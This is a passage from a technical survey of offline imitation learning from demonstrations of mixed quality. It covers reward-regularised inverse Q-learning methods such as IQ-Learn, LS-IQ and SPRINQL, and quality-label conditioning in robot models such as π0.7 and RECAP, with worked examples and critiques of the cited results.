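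When between 10 and 90 per cent of the demonstrators' samples were good, LEOS-IL earned at least twice the return of every competing method except one that trained only on the good samples, across four MuJoCo tasks. The simulated demonstrators fitted the method's assumptions exactly, so the test was favourable to LEOS-IL.

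## Regularising the learned reward so that it tracks the true one

LEOS-IL stops its policy from exploiting errors in the reward by testing the policy in the environment and retraining. An offline learner can't do that, so it has to limit the reward in advance, usually with a reward regulariser, a penalty in the training objective that restricts which reward functions can be learned. SPRINQL uses one to pull the learned reward towards an estimate based on the ranking of the datasets. SPRINQL builds on IQ-Learn, which represents the reward and the policy with a single Q-function.

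### One Q-function in place of a reward and a policy

The maximum-entropy objective searches for a reward and, for every candidate reward, for the policy that does best under it. Training two networks against each other in this way is often unstable. Garg and colleagues avoid the contest by using the soft Q-function, which counts the policy's entropy as part of the return. The best policy and the value of each state then follow directly from Q:

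π(a|s) = exp Q(s,a) / Σ exp Q(s,a′)

V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s,a′)

Since Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the reward follows too:

r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s′)]

Suppose two actions have Q-values of 10 and 9. The policy picks the first with probability 0.73, and the state has a value of 10.31. If the first action leads to a state worth 9.5 and γ is 0.99, its reward must be 10 − 9.405, or about 0.6. For a fixed policy, soft Q-functions and reward functions correspond one to one, so IQ-Learn can search over Q alone. Garg and colleagues prove that its objective is concave in Q, which means gradient steps can get stuck at a worse solution only if the network causes it.

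The formulas also show how close IQ-Learn is to cloning. Subtracting V(s) from Q(s,a) gives log π(a|s). In the offline version with a squared penalty of strength c, IQ-Learn maximises the average over the expert data of

log π(a|s) − c r(s,a)²

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning. The dynamics enter only through the second term, because r depends on the next state. The hundred rooms have no next state, so IQ-Learn uses no more information than cloning and scores about 0.55 on the expert data.

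IQ-Learn on mixed data should therefore behave like mixed cloning, and sometimes it does. *UNIQ* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2024) trained both on mixtures of safe and unsafe demonstrations in 12 simulated settings. The two methods' average returns differed by less than 1 point in 11 settings, and their safety violations were similar. The much lower scores of inverse Q-learning on mixed MuJoCo data need another explanation, perhaps overestimated Q-values.

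Garg and colleagues reported near-expert results for IQ-Learn on five MuJoCo tasks from a single expert trajectory, but in the later offline comparison it learned almost nothing from one. The difference is that their MuJoCo runs were online, and half of each training batch came from the policy's own attempts. Their offline tests used three simpler control tasks, and on one of these, Acrobot, a single trajectory was enough to match the expert.

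### What a squared penalty on the reward does

A penalty keeps the learned reward finite, and its form determines how the learner measures the distance between its own occupancy measure and the expert's. Garg and colleagues show that limiting the reward's range gives the total variation distance, requiring a smooth reward gives the Wasserstein distance, and penalising the squared reward gives the χ² divergence. None of these penalties contains information about the true reward.

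Penalising the squared reward only on expert data lets the reward fall without limit for actions the expert never takes. For example, if the expert always picks the left door in a room, the objective is highest when the left door's reward is 0 and the right door's reward falls without limit, because the penalty never applies to the right door. For continuous control, Garg and colleagues therefore also penalised the reward on the policy's own behaviour.

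Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues (2023), in *LS-IQ*, worked out the effect of this change. With equal shares of expert and policy data and a penalty strength of 1, an expert sample contributes r − r²/2 to the objective and a policy sample contributes −r − r²/2. Completing the squares gives

½ − ½(r − 1)² for expert samples

½ − ½(r + 1)² for policy samples

So the penalised objective fits a reward of +1 to the expert's behaviour and −1 to the policy's, much as SQIL assigns 1 and 0. Where both visit the same pair, the best compromise is

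r = (ρ_E − ρ_π) / (ρ_E + ρ_π)

This reward always lies between −1 and 1, which keeps training stable. But it is 0 wherever the policy visits a pair as often as the expert does, so once imitation succeeds, it is 0 along the expert's whole path, even if the true reward varies there. This kind of reward is useful for training a policy but is a poor estimate of what the expert was trying to achieve.

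Al-Hafez and colleagues also found that IQ-Learn wrongly assigns a value of 0 to the state after an episode ends. If every step by the policy earns −1, continuing forever is worth −100 at γ = 0.99, so falling over and ending the episode appears better than carrying on. LS-IQ instead gives that state its long-run value, which is −100 for the policy and +100 for the expert. In a small navigation task where entering a red area ended the episode, the agent reached the goal reliably with the corrected rule but not with IQ-Learn's.

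*RIZE* (Karimi and Ebadzadeh, 2025) lets the two targets change during training, each following the average reward of its own dataset. If the targets followed the averages exactly, the penalty would measure only how much rewards vary within each dataset and would no longer limit the gap between the two averages. In the paper's online tests on Ant with three demonstrations, moving both targets worked better than moving only one or pulling all rewards towards 0. RIZE was also the only tested method to reach expert level on Humanoid, although the curves behind that claim show only the best quarter of the episode returns.

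### Why matching a mixture rewards non-expert behaviour

All these methods assume that the demonstrations come from an expert. Hoang and colleagues start SPRINQL by extending the objective to several datasets, ranked from the expert's (dataset 1) to the worst (dataset N). Each has a weight wᵢ. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for better datasets. The first term of the maximum-entropy objective, the expert's average reward, becomes

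w₁E₁[r] + w₂E₂[r] + … + w_N E_N[r]

where Eᵢ is the average over dataset i. This is the average reward of a single imaginary demonstrator whose occupancy measure is the weighted mixture. Without any further restriction, the best policy copies that demonstrator, as in mixed cloning. With weights of 0.6 for an expert who scores 1 and 0.4 for a non-expert who scores 0.4, its return is 0.76, even with unlimited data.

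The result is worse with only ten expert records, because the weight of the expert data is concentrated in a few rooms. In a room with one expert record at p = 0.4, the rewarded door makes up 96 per cent of the weighted data, and the objective gives it a reward 3.2 higher than the other door's. In a room without an expert record, all records have the same weight whatever the dataset weights are, so the objective still gives the more popular door the higher reward.

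### A reference reward from the ranking

SPRINQL therefore adds information about which behaviour deserves a high reward. Before the main training, it estimates a reference reward r̄(s,a) from the ranked datasets, using a loss with two parts. The first is T-REX's ranking loss, applied to trajectories from different datasets. The second sums the squared differences in reward between all pairs of steps in the same dataset, so that steps from demonstrators of the same level get similar rewards.

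The main objective then includes a penalty for departing from the reference:

max over r, min over π of { Σ wᵢEᵢ[r] − E_π[r] − H(π) − α E_U[(r − r̄)²] }

E_U is the weighted average over all the datasets, and α sets the strength of the penalty. IQ-Learn's penalty pulls every reward towards 0, and LS-IQ's pulls rewards towards a fixed number for each source. SPRINQL's target can differ between state-action pairs, so its penalty can correct a high reward that the matching term gives to a common mistake.

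Whether it does so depends on how the reference reward generalises. In the hundred rooms, suppose the learner can set a separate reference reward for every pair of room and door. All pairs that appear only in the non-expert data then get the same reference reward, because both parts of the loss weight each pair by its number of records. The penalty can't favour either door in a room without an expert record, so the choice depends on the matching term, which favours the more popular door. That door is the correct one at p = 0.8 but not at p = 0.4.

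The result changes if the rewarded doors have brass handles and the reference reward depends only on the handle. Let r̄ be 1 for brass and 0 for steel, and let α be 1, the value that Hoang and colleagues used. At p = 0.4, the policy picks the rewarded door with probability 0.63 in a room without an expert record, compared with 0.40 for matching alone. If it always takes its most likely door, it scores 1. At p = 0.8, the penalty lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.76, because matching alone would make the two rewards differ by 1.39, and the penalty pulls that difference towards 1. So the scale of the reference reward matters as well as its order, and a ranking contains no direct information about scale.

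SPRINQL also uses the reference reward to set the weights. Each wᵢ is the average reference reward in dataset i divided by the sum of these averages, so averages of 1.0, 0.6 and 0.4 give weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A weakness of this calculation is that the weights depend partly on a constant that the ranking does not determine, and which can instead depend on things like the starting point of the network's training. If all recordings have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes neither part of the loss, but it does change the weights. Adding 1 here would give averages of 2.0, 1.6 and 1.4 and weights of 0.40, 0.32 and 0.28. Hoang and colleagues compared the learned weights with three sets chosen by hand, roughly in the ratios 10:7:4, 10:3:2 and 10:8:7, and concluded that the learned weights were good estimates.

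### Restoring a solvable objective

IQ-Learn owes its simplicity to the fact that, for any Q, the best policy in the inner search is the softmax formula above. SPRINQL's penalty breaks this. Written in terms of Q, and leaving out the discount factor as Hoang and colleagues do in their expansion, the penalty is

(Q − V′ − r̄)²

where V′ is the value of the next state under the policy. The inner search tries to make the whole objective as small as possible. The matching terms get smaller as V′ rises, so they favour the best policy for Q. The penalty enters with a minus sign, so it favours whatever makes Q − V′ differ most from r̄. If Q − V′ is already above r̄, a policy that acts badly lowers V′ and increases the difference. The two parts then pull in opposite directions. Hoang and colleagues prove that the objective is no longer convex in the policy and that the softmax policy may not be the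 solution.

To solve this, they expand the square and change one term:

(Q − r̄)² + V′² + 2(r̄ − Q)V′

becomes

(Q − r̄)² + V′² + 2 max(r̄ − Q, 0)V′

With the max operation, known as ReLU in neural networks, every term involving V′ grows with V′ as long as V′ is not negative, so the penalty and the matching terms favour the same policy. The softmax formula holds again, and the objective is concave in Q. The substitute penalty is never smaller than the true one, so the new objective is a lower bound on the original.

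The proof needs Q to be at least 0, which Hoang and colleagues justify by saying experts' rewards are typically non-negative. But in the Panda-gym tasks, the true reward is −1 at every step until the robot finishes. The proof also has a gap for continuous actions, which all nine of their tasks use. The soft value V′ includes −log π, and a probability density can exceed 1, so V′ can be negative even if Q is not. SPRINQL worked well on these tasks, but the theory doesn't fully cover them.

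Finally, to deal with untried actions, SPRINQL subtracts from its objective β times the sum of Q-values for actions drawn from a chosen distribution. This term has a similar purpose to conservative Q-learning, but that method's guarantees don't carry over because SPRINQL's objective is different. Hoang and colleagues instead prove that the term doesn't increase the sum of Q-values over the chosen actions.

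### How far the lower bound is from the original

The substitute penalty equals the true one if Q is no higher than r̄ everywhere. But Q is the total of all future rewards and r̄ is the reward for one step, so in a long task a correct Q will usually be much higher. Suppose r̄ = 1, the next state has a value of 9 and Q = 10. These values are perfectly consistent, since 10 − 9 = 1. The true penalty is 0. The substitute is

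9² + 9² + 0 = 162

The two squares are still there, and the negative term that should cancel them has gone.

The substitute therefore penalises large Q-values themselves, as well as rewards that differ from the reference. For example, a state might have a single action that leads back to the same state, with a reference reward of 1 and, this time, γ = 0.99. The true penalty is smallest at the correct Q-value, which is 100. The substitute, with the discount restored in the same places, is smallest at Q = 1. The matching terms cancel in this state, so nothing in the objective pushes Q back up. Q = 1 implies a reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, instead of the reference reward of 1 that the penalty was supposed to enforce.

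Maximising the lower bound doesn't necessarily drive the original objective towards its maximum, although Hoang and colleagues argue that it does. The bound is too loose to guarantee this, and the two objectives may have quite different solutions. In long tasks, maximising the bound pulls each Q-value towards the reference reward for the current step, which should make the policy more short-sighted. This may do little damage in practice, because the reference reward tends to be high at every expert-like step, so a policy that collects it one step at a time already stays close to the expert. Short-sightedness would be more likely to do damage if the reference reward were high only on completing a task.

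LS-IQ has a related inconsistency, since its penalty on the policy's behaviour also changes which policy is best. Al-Hafez and colleagues derived an exact correction that uses an additional network, but it had little effect on performance. SPRINQL could plausibly also perform well despite some error in its objective, but LS-IQ's error is of a different kind, and nobody seems to have measured SPRINQL's.

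### Scores with three quality levels and with two

Hoang and colleagues tested SPRINQL on the noisy-expert datasets already described, and also on a version with only one non-expert dataset. The table compares it with the best of the other methods on each task:

| Task | SPRINQL, three levels | Best other, three levels | SPRINQL, two levels | Best other, two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 73.6 | 14.2 | 49.2 | 3.4 |
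| Ant | 77.0 | 47.3 | 56.9 | 39.6 |
| Walker | 87.9 | 66.1 | 77.8 | 46.1 |
| Hopper | 70.0 | 66.0 | 39.1 | 87.0 |
| Humanoid | 82.9 | 19.6 | 32.4 | 28.6 |
| Reach | 99.8 | 97.7 | 93.9 | 98.2 |
| Push | 72.0 | 36.9 | 61.3 | 38.4 |
| Pick and place | 63.2 | 25.0 | 64.2 | 27.7 |
| Slide | 37.7 | 11.6 | 26.6 | 14.5 |

The main comparison covers six of these tasks with three levels, on which SPRINQL averages 67.7 and the next best method 15.4. SPRINQL's lead is smallest on the three tasks left for the appendix, Walker, Hopper and Reach. On Hopper, its 4-point lead is well within the variation between runs. Even so, SPRINQL has the highest average score on each of the nine tasks, often by a wide margin.

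Part of the margin comes from extra information. SPRINQL is given the ranking of the two non-expert datasets, whereas DWBC, DemoDICE and TRAIL are given them as a single pool. With two levels, one expert and one non-expert, SPRINQL loses that advantage and its MuJoCo average falls from 78.3 to 51.1, still well above the next best average of 29.4. Hoang and colleagues attribute the fall to the missing ranking, without which the true reward is harder to infer. But the two-level version also has 25,000 non-expert steps instead of 35,000, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. The loss of data probably explains only a small part of the fall, since the average for mixed cloning fell only from 31.1 to 28.2.

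Two ablations, run on all the tasks, test the main terms of the objective. One removes the penalty, leaving weighted matching. The other removes matching and runs Q-learning on the reference reward, which amounts to an offline version of T-REX. Both keep the conservative term. The full method outperformed both, and Hoang and colleagues report that dropping the conservative term also reduced performance. So neither a weighted mixture nor a ranking-based reward alone accounts for the results.

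SPRINQL needs a lot of non-expert data. Training on Ant became unstable when the non-expert datasets totalled only 15,000 steps. Raising the expert data from 1,000 to 5,000 steps improved all the methods considerably on two MuJoCo tasks. The same fivefold increase, from 100 to 500 steps, had little effect on Push and none on the pick-and-place task, possibly because an expert needs only a few steps to finish and 500 steps is still a small sample.

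Hoang and colleagues say they have no theory of how the penalty makes up for scarce expert data, or of how dataset sizes affect the result. The argument for the penalty therefore rests on the intuition behind it and on the ablations, all of which use data where the non-experts' errors are random noise.

### Does the learned reward track the true one?

IQ-Learn and SPRINQL both produce a policy and a reward, with the reward computed as r = Q − γV′. IQ-Learn reports a correlation of 0.99 between learned and true rewards on Hopper. It also notes that the learned reward depends on the environment's dynamics, so it may not carry over if the robot's weight or the floor changes.

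To test SPRINQL's reward, Hoang and colleagues took a trained policy, added increasing amounts of random noise to its actions, and compared the learned return of each run with the true return. Their plots show a roughly linear relationship on all five MuJoCo tasks. The version without the penalty and the version without matching each failed to show this relationship on some tasks. This is the most direct evidence that combining the terms improves the reward.

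The test is narrow, however, because the non-expert data also came from adding noise to actions. SPRINQL's reference reward is based on a ranking that places noisier demonstrators lower. Any reward that detects jitter would pass, even if it didn't reward walking forward. A better test would include competent-looking mistakes, such as a robot that walks smoothly but in the wrong direction or too slowly.

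Episode length may also account for some of the agreement. A noisy Hopper or Walker falls sooner, so even a constant positive reward per step would give a total that rises with the true return. D-REX had to rule out the same explanation in Atari games. Ant and HalfCheetah are better evidence because their episodes almost always last a fixed number of steps, as Al-Hafez and colleagues note.

Finally, a linear relationship between returns doesn't show that the learned reward has the right scale. The lower bound could shrink every reward a hundredfold and the plots would still be linear. That wouldn't change how two runs rank, but it would matter to anyone who added the learned reward to another term, such as a penalty for using energy.

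### Demonstrations of what to avoid

SPRINQL gives even its worst dataset a positive weight, so the policy still imitates it a little. Two later methods by members of the same group treat some demonstrations as behaviour to avoid. UNIQ, from 2024, uses no labelled expert data, only a set of undesirable demonstrations and a larger unlabelled set that contains both good and bad ones. It reverses IQ-Learn's objective to find a reward that is low on the undesirable data and a policy that maximises that reward.

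The reversal stops the reward and the policy from competing, which removes one source of instability, but it also makes the objective neither convex nor concave in Q. Hoang and colleagues also show that the softmax formula for the policy still holds. UNIQ then extracts its final policy by weighted cloning on the unlabelled data, so it can only select behaviour that appears in that data.

UNIQ was tested on robots that earn a return for reaching goals or pressing buttons and incur a cost for unsafe contact. It had the lowest cost in all 12 settings. At the easiest of three difficulty levels, a car pressing buttons had a cost of 35.9, compared with 132.3 for mixed cloning, but much of that safety came from doing very little of the task, as its return was only 2.3, compared with 14.1. The trade-off between cost and return was better in the goal tasks. With 400 safe and 1,600 unsafe trajectories,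 a simpler robot's cost fell from 48.8 to 27.1, while its return fell only from 27.1 to 23.4.

In the hundred rooms, if the learner treats the 10,000 non-expert records as undesirable, a reward that is low on them favours the less popular door in each room. That door is correct in almost every room at p = 0.4 but wrong in almost every room at p = 0.8, where most of the behaviour labelled undesirable was correct. Hoang and colleagues list such mislabelling among the open problems, since a trajectory that breaks a safety rule may still contain many good actions.

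Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, use expert and bad demonstrations together. Their method, ContraDICE, minimises

KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_E) − α KL(ρ_π ‖ ρ_B)

where ρ_B describes the bad data. The policy moves towards the expert and away from the bad demonstrators. They prove that this is convex as long as α is at most 1. Consider again the room where the expert picks the rewarded door 99 per cent of the time and the other demonstrator 40 per cent. DemoDICE, which is drawn towards both, picked it with probability 0.89. With α = 0.5, the policy that minimises ContraDICE's objective picks it with probability above 0.999. If the bad demonstrator behaves exactly like the expert in some room, the two terms partly cancel and the policy still copies the expert there. This gives ContraDICE some protection against bad demonstrations that are partly good.

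As in SPRINQL, the practical objective is a simpler lower bound on the derived objective. It replaces an exponential with a straight line and is exact only where the reward implied by Q is 0. For example, where the exponential is e⁻¹ (about 0.37), the line gives 0.

The experiments cover 18 datasets for walking robots, robot hands and a simulated kitchen. Each has one expert trajectory, ten bad ones, and a large unlabelled set containing 30 hidden expert trajectories. On a scale where the experts average about 104, the results were:

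| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Cloning, expert trajectory only | 2.9 |
| Cloning, unlabelled data | 26.4 |
| ILID | 32.4 |
| DWBC, adapted to use the bad data | 9.2 |
| ContraDICE without the bad data | 78.8 |
| ContraDICE | 94.1 |

The ten bad trajectories raised ContraDICE's average by 15 points. The largest gain, from 34.5 to 92.1, was on a task where a robot hand moves a ball to a target. The trajectories helped so much partly because they came from the same source as most of the unlabelled data, and so showed quite precisely which part of it to reject. The value of α also varied by task, which gives the full method a slight advantage because the version without bad data always has α = 0. DWBC's low score shows that a bad dataset does not help a method that uses it poorly. SPRINQL was not included in the comparison, so it remains unclear whether avoiding the worst data works better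 than giving it a small weight and a low reference reward.

### Fixing the reward with a known value

A penalty chooses among rewards that explain the data equally well, but it can't show which is the true one. Kang (2026) makes this point about IQ-Learn in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*. Kang also proves that the maximum-entropy model is the same as dynamic discrete choice, a model economists have long used to infer people's preferences from their choices. The standard solution in that field is an anchor action, whose true reward is known in every state.

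Behaviour alone gives log π(a|s), which equals Q(s,a) − V(s), so it leaves V(s) open. If the anchor action a₀ has a reward of 0, its Q-value is just the discounted value of the next state, and

V(s) = γE[V(s′)] − log π(a₀|s)

where s′ follows the anchor action. This equation has only one solution, which then determines every other reward. Suppose visitors to a room can also turn back, which is known to earn 0. If they turn back 10 per cent of the time, take the left door 60 per cent of the time and the right door 30 per cent, the rewards are log 6, or 1.79, for the left door and log 3, or 1.10, for the right.

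*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) extends this approach to a wider class of known constraints. It fits the policy with an ordinary classifier, estimates Q by regression, and then calculates the reward. Its error guarantee has separate terms for the first two steps, and in its experiments it recovered rewards better than an earlier anchor-action method. All of this assumes that the demonstrator's choices follow the true rewards. With non-expert data, an anchor would fix the scale of a reward that still justifies the non-experts' mistakes, so it could complement a ranking but not replace one.

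*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also recovers the reward last, and it uses supplementary data. It first obtains a Q-function and a value function, setting their level by treating the value after an episode ends as zero. It then computes Q(s,a) − γV(s′) for every expert and supplementary transition, clips extreme values, and trains a reward network on the results. Every method that recovers rewards with this formula subtracts one large number from another to get a small one. If values are around 100 and rewards around 1, a 1 per cent error in either value is as large as the reward itself.

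A learner that only needs a good policy may not need to restrict the reward at all. Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, start from IQ-Learn's objective without the penalty and the entropy term. They prove that their algorithm, SPOIL, comes within ε of the expert's return with a number of expert trajectories of order

d / ((1 − γ)⁴ε²)

if the Q-function of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features. Unlike the usual guarantees for cloning, this doesn't require the expert's policy to belong to a known class. But with γ = 0.99 and an error of a tenth of the largest possible return, the formula gives about a million trajectories per feature, leaving out constants and logarithms. It therefore offers no assurance to someone with ten demonstrations, and it makes no use of non-expert data.

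## Telling the policy how good each demonstration was

Most of the methods so far use an estimate of quality to decide what the policy should imitate. They drop demonstrations, weight them or turn them into a reward. Quality conditioning keeps all the demonstrations and gives the policy one more input, a label q for how good each one was. Training is ordinary cloning on everything:

maximise Σ log π(a|s,q) over all recorded triples (s,a,q)

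When the policy acts, it always receives the label for the best demonstrations. Clumsy demonstrations still train the network, but it learns to associate their actions with a label it never receives when acting. PAVE trains its policy this way.

### How a label changes the proportions

Bayes' rule shows what a label does to the proportions of actions that the policy learns:

p(a|s,q) = p(a|s) × p(q|s,a) / p(q|s)

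The first factor, p(a|s), is the probability that mixed cloning would give action a in state s. The fraction compares how often action a receives label q with how often the average action in that state does. An action that receives the label twice as often as average becomes twice as likely as it would be under mixed cloning.

Suppose someone labels each record from the hundred rooms at p = 0.4 as good or bad, with an error rate of 10 per cent. In a typical room, 36 of the 40 records of the rewarded door get the label "good", and so do 6 of the 60 records of the other door. A policy conditioned on the label "good" picks the rewarded door with probability 36/42, or 0.86, compared with 0.40 for mixed cloning. This probability falls to 0.61 with an error rate of 30 per cent, and to 0.40 with 50 per cent, because the label then carries no information.

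The fraction in Bayes' rule works much like the density ratio in ISW-BC, except that the policy learns it implicitly, without a separate classifier. Conditioning the policy on the best label produces the average behaviour of the demonstrations with that label, including their mistakes, and weighting has the same limitation.

### Rooms where nobody has the best label

That example assumed labels in every room. In the original problem, records are labeled only by source, ten as "expert" and 10,000 as "non-expert". On average, 9.6 rooms have an expert record, and there, conditioning the policy on "expert" gives the right door. The other 90.4 rooms have no record with that label, so a policy that can set its probabilities separately for every room and label guesses in them. Its overall score is 0.55, the same as with expert-only training.

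A neural network shares parameters between rooms, so it will behave more systematically, though the objective doesn't determine how. It may ignore the label and score the same as mixed training, 0.80 at p = 0.8 and 0.40 at p = 0.4. Or it may learn how the expert's choice relates to the popular one in the rooms with expert records, and apply that relation everywhere. It would then always take the popular door at p = 0.8, which scores 1.00, and the unpopular door at p = 0.4, which scores 0.98.

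Learning such a rule barely lowers the training loss. At p = 0.8, a policy that ignores the label gives the expert's door a probability of about 0.8 in the expert's rooms. This adds 0.22 to the loss for each expert record, or 2.2 in total, which is about 0.04 per cent of a training loss of about 5,000. Labels are more likely to work when every quality level is common and the levels differ in similar ways across situations.

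### π0.7: labels for speed, quality and mistakes

Robot data from many tasks can meet both conditions. The robotics company Physical Intelligence used quality labels in π0.7, a model with about 5 billion parameters that turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. The training data, described in Ai, Amin and colleagues' *π0.7* (2026), includes failed episodes, demonstrations with many mistakes, and recordings of earlier models working on their own. According to the company's announcement, also titled *π0.7* (2026), such recordings would ordinarily risk teaching the model worse actions, but labels for quality or speed make them usable.

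Each training example can carry three such labels, as text in the prompt:

- speed, which is the length of the episode, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps
- quality, a score from 1 to 5 for the whole episode
- mistake, which records whether the robot made an error in this particular segment, such as missing a grasp

The speed label comes from the recording, and people provide the other two. The mistake label accounts for changes in quality within a demonstration.

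Training leaves out all three labels in 15 per cent of examples. In the rest, it drops each label independently with 5 per cent probability, so about 73 per cent of examples keep all three. The model learns to act both with and without labels, which the guidance technique described below requires.

At run time, Ai and colleagues set quality to 5, mistake to false, and speed to the 15th percentile of the episode lengths recorded for the task. This speed is fast but not the fastest, which probably helps by keeping the request within a range that is common in the training data.

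### Asking for more than the best label

A policy that asks for the best label can still be too close to average. Classifier-free guidance, a technique from image generation, exaggerates the label's effect. π0.7 generates actions by removing noise in steps, and each step follows a direction in which the action becomes more probable. With guidance, that direction is

∇ log π(a|s,q) + β [∇ log π(a|s,q) − ∇ log π(a|s)]

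The term in brackets is the difference that the label makes, and β sets how much of it to add. Ai and colleagues used values of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2. Roughly speaking, the policy then samples actions in proportion to

π(a|s,q) × [π(a|s,q) / π(a|s)]^β

The choice of door has no gradient, but the second formula applies to it directly. Anna and Ben pick the rewarded door 40 and 10 per cent of the time and have equally many records in every room, so without a label the policy picks it with probability 0.25. With the label "Anna", the probability is 0.40. Guidance raises this to 0.62 at β = 1.3 and 0.75 at β = 2.2, so the policy becomes much better than either demonstrator without any expert data.

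This works because Anna acts better than Ben in every room. Guidance also amplifies any other difference between their demonstrations. If Anna had a habit of turning left that Ben didn't share, a guided policy would turn left more often than she does.

### What the labels contributed

Ai and colleagues compared the full model with two others on folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. One was trained without the speed, quality and mistake labels, and the other without the recordings of autonomous attempts. The full model did better than both on every task, and the gap was largest in throughput, the number of successes per hour. One would expect this, because the full model can be prompted to work faster, while a policy trained without speed labels copies the mixture of speeds in its data.

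The second comparison is weaker evidence about bad data than it seems, because the autonomous recordings include attempts by π∗0.6, an earlier Physical Intelligence model whose specialist versions were trained on the same tasks with reinforcement learning. Some of this "non-expert" data therefore came from very capable policies, and Ai and colleagues describe the process as a kind of distillation. The resulting general model matched the specialists' success and folded laundry and built boxes faster than they did.

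A more controlled experiment used only human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts. Ai and colleagues ranked the demonstrations by speed and fold quality, then made four datasets from the best 30, 50, 80 and 100 per cent. They trained two models from scratch on each dataset, one with labels and one without. Performance with labels kept rising up to the full dataset, but without them it could fall as the dataset grew and its average quality declined.

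Training the unlabelled model on the best 30 per cent of demonstrations is close to expert-only training, and training it on all of them is mixed training. Adding the same weaker demonstrations had the opposite effect when the model was given quality labels, which is good evidence that the harm came from treating all samples alike. However, this evidence covers only one task, for which people had rated the demonstrations, and even the weakest demonstrations came from human operators trying to fold properly.

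Another test removed the 20 per cent of the robot data with the most diverse tasks. This clearly lowered performance on simple new tasks, while removing a random 20 per cent did much less damage. A filter based only on quality could discard this diverse data, whereas labelling keeps it.

### Computing the label from a value function

People have to rate π0.7's demonstrations. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the quality labels with a method called RECAP, which needs only a record of whether each episode succeeded. RECAP gives a reward of −1 for every step and a large penalty if the episode ends in failure, so the value of a state in a successful episode is minus the number of steps left. A separate network learns to predict this value from the camera images and the instruction.

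The advantage of an action then compares two predictions that are N steps apart:

A = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(state N steps later) − V(state now)

Suppose N = 50 and the network predicts that the robot needs another 400 steps. If it predicts 330 more steps 50 steps later, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps compared with what was normal in that situation. If it predicts 380 because the robot has dropped the shirt, the advantage is −30.

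RECAP compares this number with a threshold and converts it into the text "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". Amin and colleagues chose the threshold for each task so that about 30 per cent of the demonstration data counted as positive in the first stage of training, and generally about 40 per cent of the robot's own attempts in later stages. For folding T-shirts and shorts, they set it so that only about 10 per cent counted as positive, because the demonstrations were reliable but slow. Corrections by a human operator always count as positive. Training omits the label 30 per cent of the time.

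A strict threshold and strong guidance both steer the policy toward better-than-average behaviour. Amin and colleagues relied mainly on the threshold because they found that strong guidance pushes actions to the edge of what the policy has learned and can make the robot's movements too aggressive. Their guidance formula starts from the policy without a label, so β = 1 gives the plain labelled policy, which π0.7's formula gives at β = 0.

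A known result supports this approach. If the label becomes more likely as the advantage rises, a policy conditioned on the label is at least as good as the policy that produced the data, which here is the whole mixture of human operators and earlier models. The result therefore guarantees a policy at least as good as one trained to imitate the mixture, but not one better than a policy trained on the experts alone.

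### Results with practice on the task

RECAP collects new attempts, recomputes the labels and trains again, so the full method is not offline. It more than doubled throughput on espresso and the hardest laundry task, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations. It succeeded on more than 90 per cent of attempts at every task except that laundry task. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts each, without human corrections, raised throughput by 50 per cent.

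These gains combine the effects of the labels and the new data. To separate the two, Amin and colleagues tested two other methods on the T-shirt task, using the same data and a value function. Advantage-weighted regression, which clones actions but gives larger weights to those with a higher advantage, reached a reasonable success rate but produced much slower policies. A version of the policy-gradient method PPO was stable but did not perform well. With either method, it was hard to improve on the policy trained on demonstrations. On this task, labelling the actions worked better than weighting them. Amin and colleagues argue that weighting in effect discards much of the data.

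In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, from a starting position where the earlier policy often failed. After two rounds, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The main text says this required no human corrections, but the appendix lists 658 correction episodes for the same experiment, so the result may not show that a policy can learn from labelled mistakes alone.

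### Source labels in language models

Earlier work on language models used source labels. In 2023, Wang, Cheng and colleagues introduced OpenChat, trained on about 70,000 conversations that users had shared online. About 6,000 contained answers by GPT-4, and the rest contained answers by the weaker GPT-3.5. Each training example began with a marker for its source, and the GPT-3.5 examples had less weight in the objective. When people used the model, the prompt always contained the GPT-4 marker.

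This method relies on generalising across questions, as the hundred rooms example illustrates. Most questions had an answer from only one source, so the model had to infer from other questions how GPT-4 would have answered. That inference is plausible for language, where the better model's answers differ in recognisable ways, such as being more complete. It is harder when good and bad demonstrations differ in a fact that nobody has recorded.

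Gao, Wettig and colleagues applied a similar idea to a model's initial training in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025). They put the source website's address before each text, then left it out in a final stage so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched one trained normally, using a third less data. Adding Wikipedia's address to a prompt reduced harmful output, and adding a quiz site's address improved answers to general-knowledge questions. The quiz site was invented, so the model must have generalised from similar names.

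### Labels that are wrong and labels that the policy ignores

Labels can fail to help a policy because they are wrong or because they barely affect its actions. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) studied both problems on two real robots, one stacking three bowls and the other hanging a key on a hook. Each robot had 200 demonstrations that ended in success, 100 of them standard and 100 containing deliberate failed attempts followed by a recovery.

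They first compared ways of labelling individual moments. RECAP-style labels, which come from thresholding differences in predicted progress, were almost always right when positive, but on the bowl task they missed 29 per cent of the moments that deserved a positive label. Subtracting one uncertain prediction from another can produce an error as large as the difference itself, and near the threshold even a small error can flip the label.

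ALIGN avoids the subtraction by training a classifier on pairs of images from the same standard demonstration to recognise whether the second was taken more than 30 frames after the first. For images 50 frames apart, the classifier should output yes when the robot is making normal progress and no when it is stuck or repeating a step. This reduced the share of missed moments on the bowl task to 21 per cent, while positive labels remained about as reliable.

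The second problem lies inside the network. If the label is a phrase in the prompt, it has to pass through the large vision-language part before it reaches the part that generates actions, and little of it may survive. ALIGN feeds the label directly into every layer of the action generator. The success rates over 30 attempts each, in per cent, were:

| Training data and label | Bowl stacking | Key hanging |
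|---|---|---|
| Standard demonstrations, no label | 46.7 | 6.7 |
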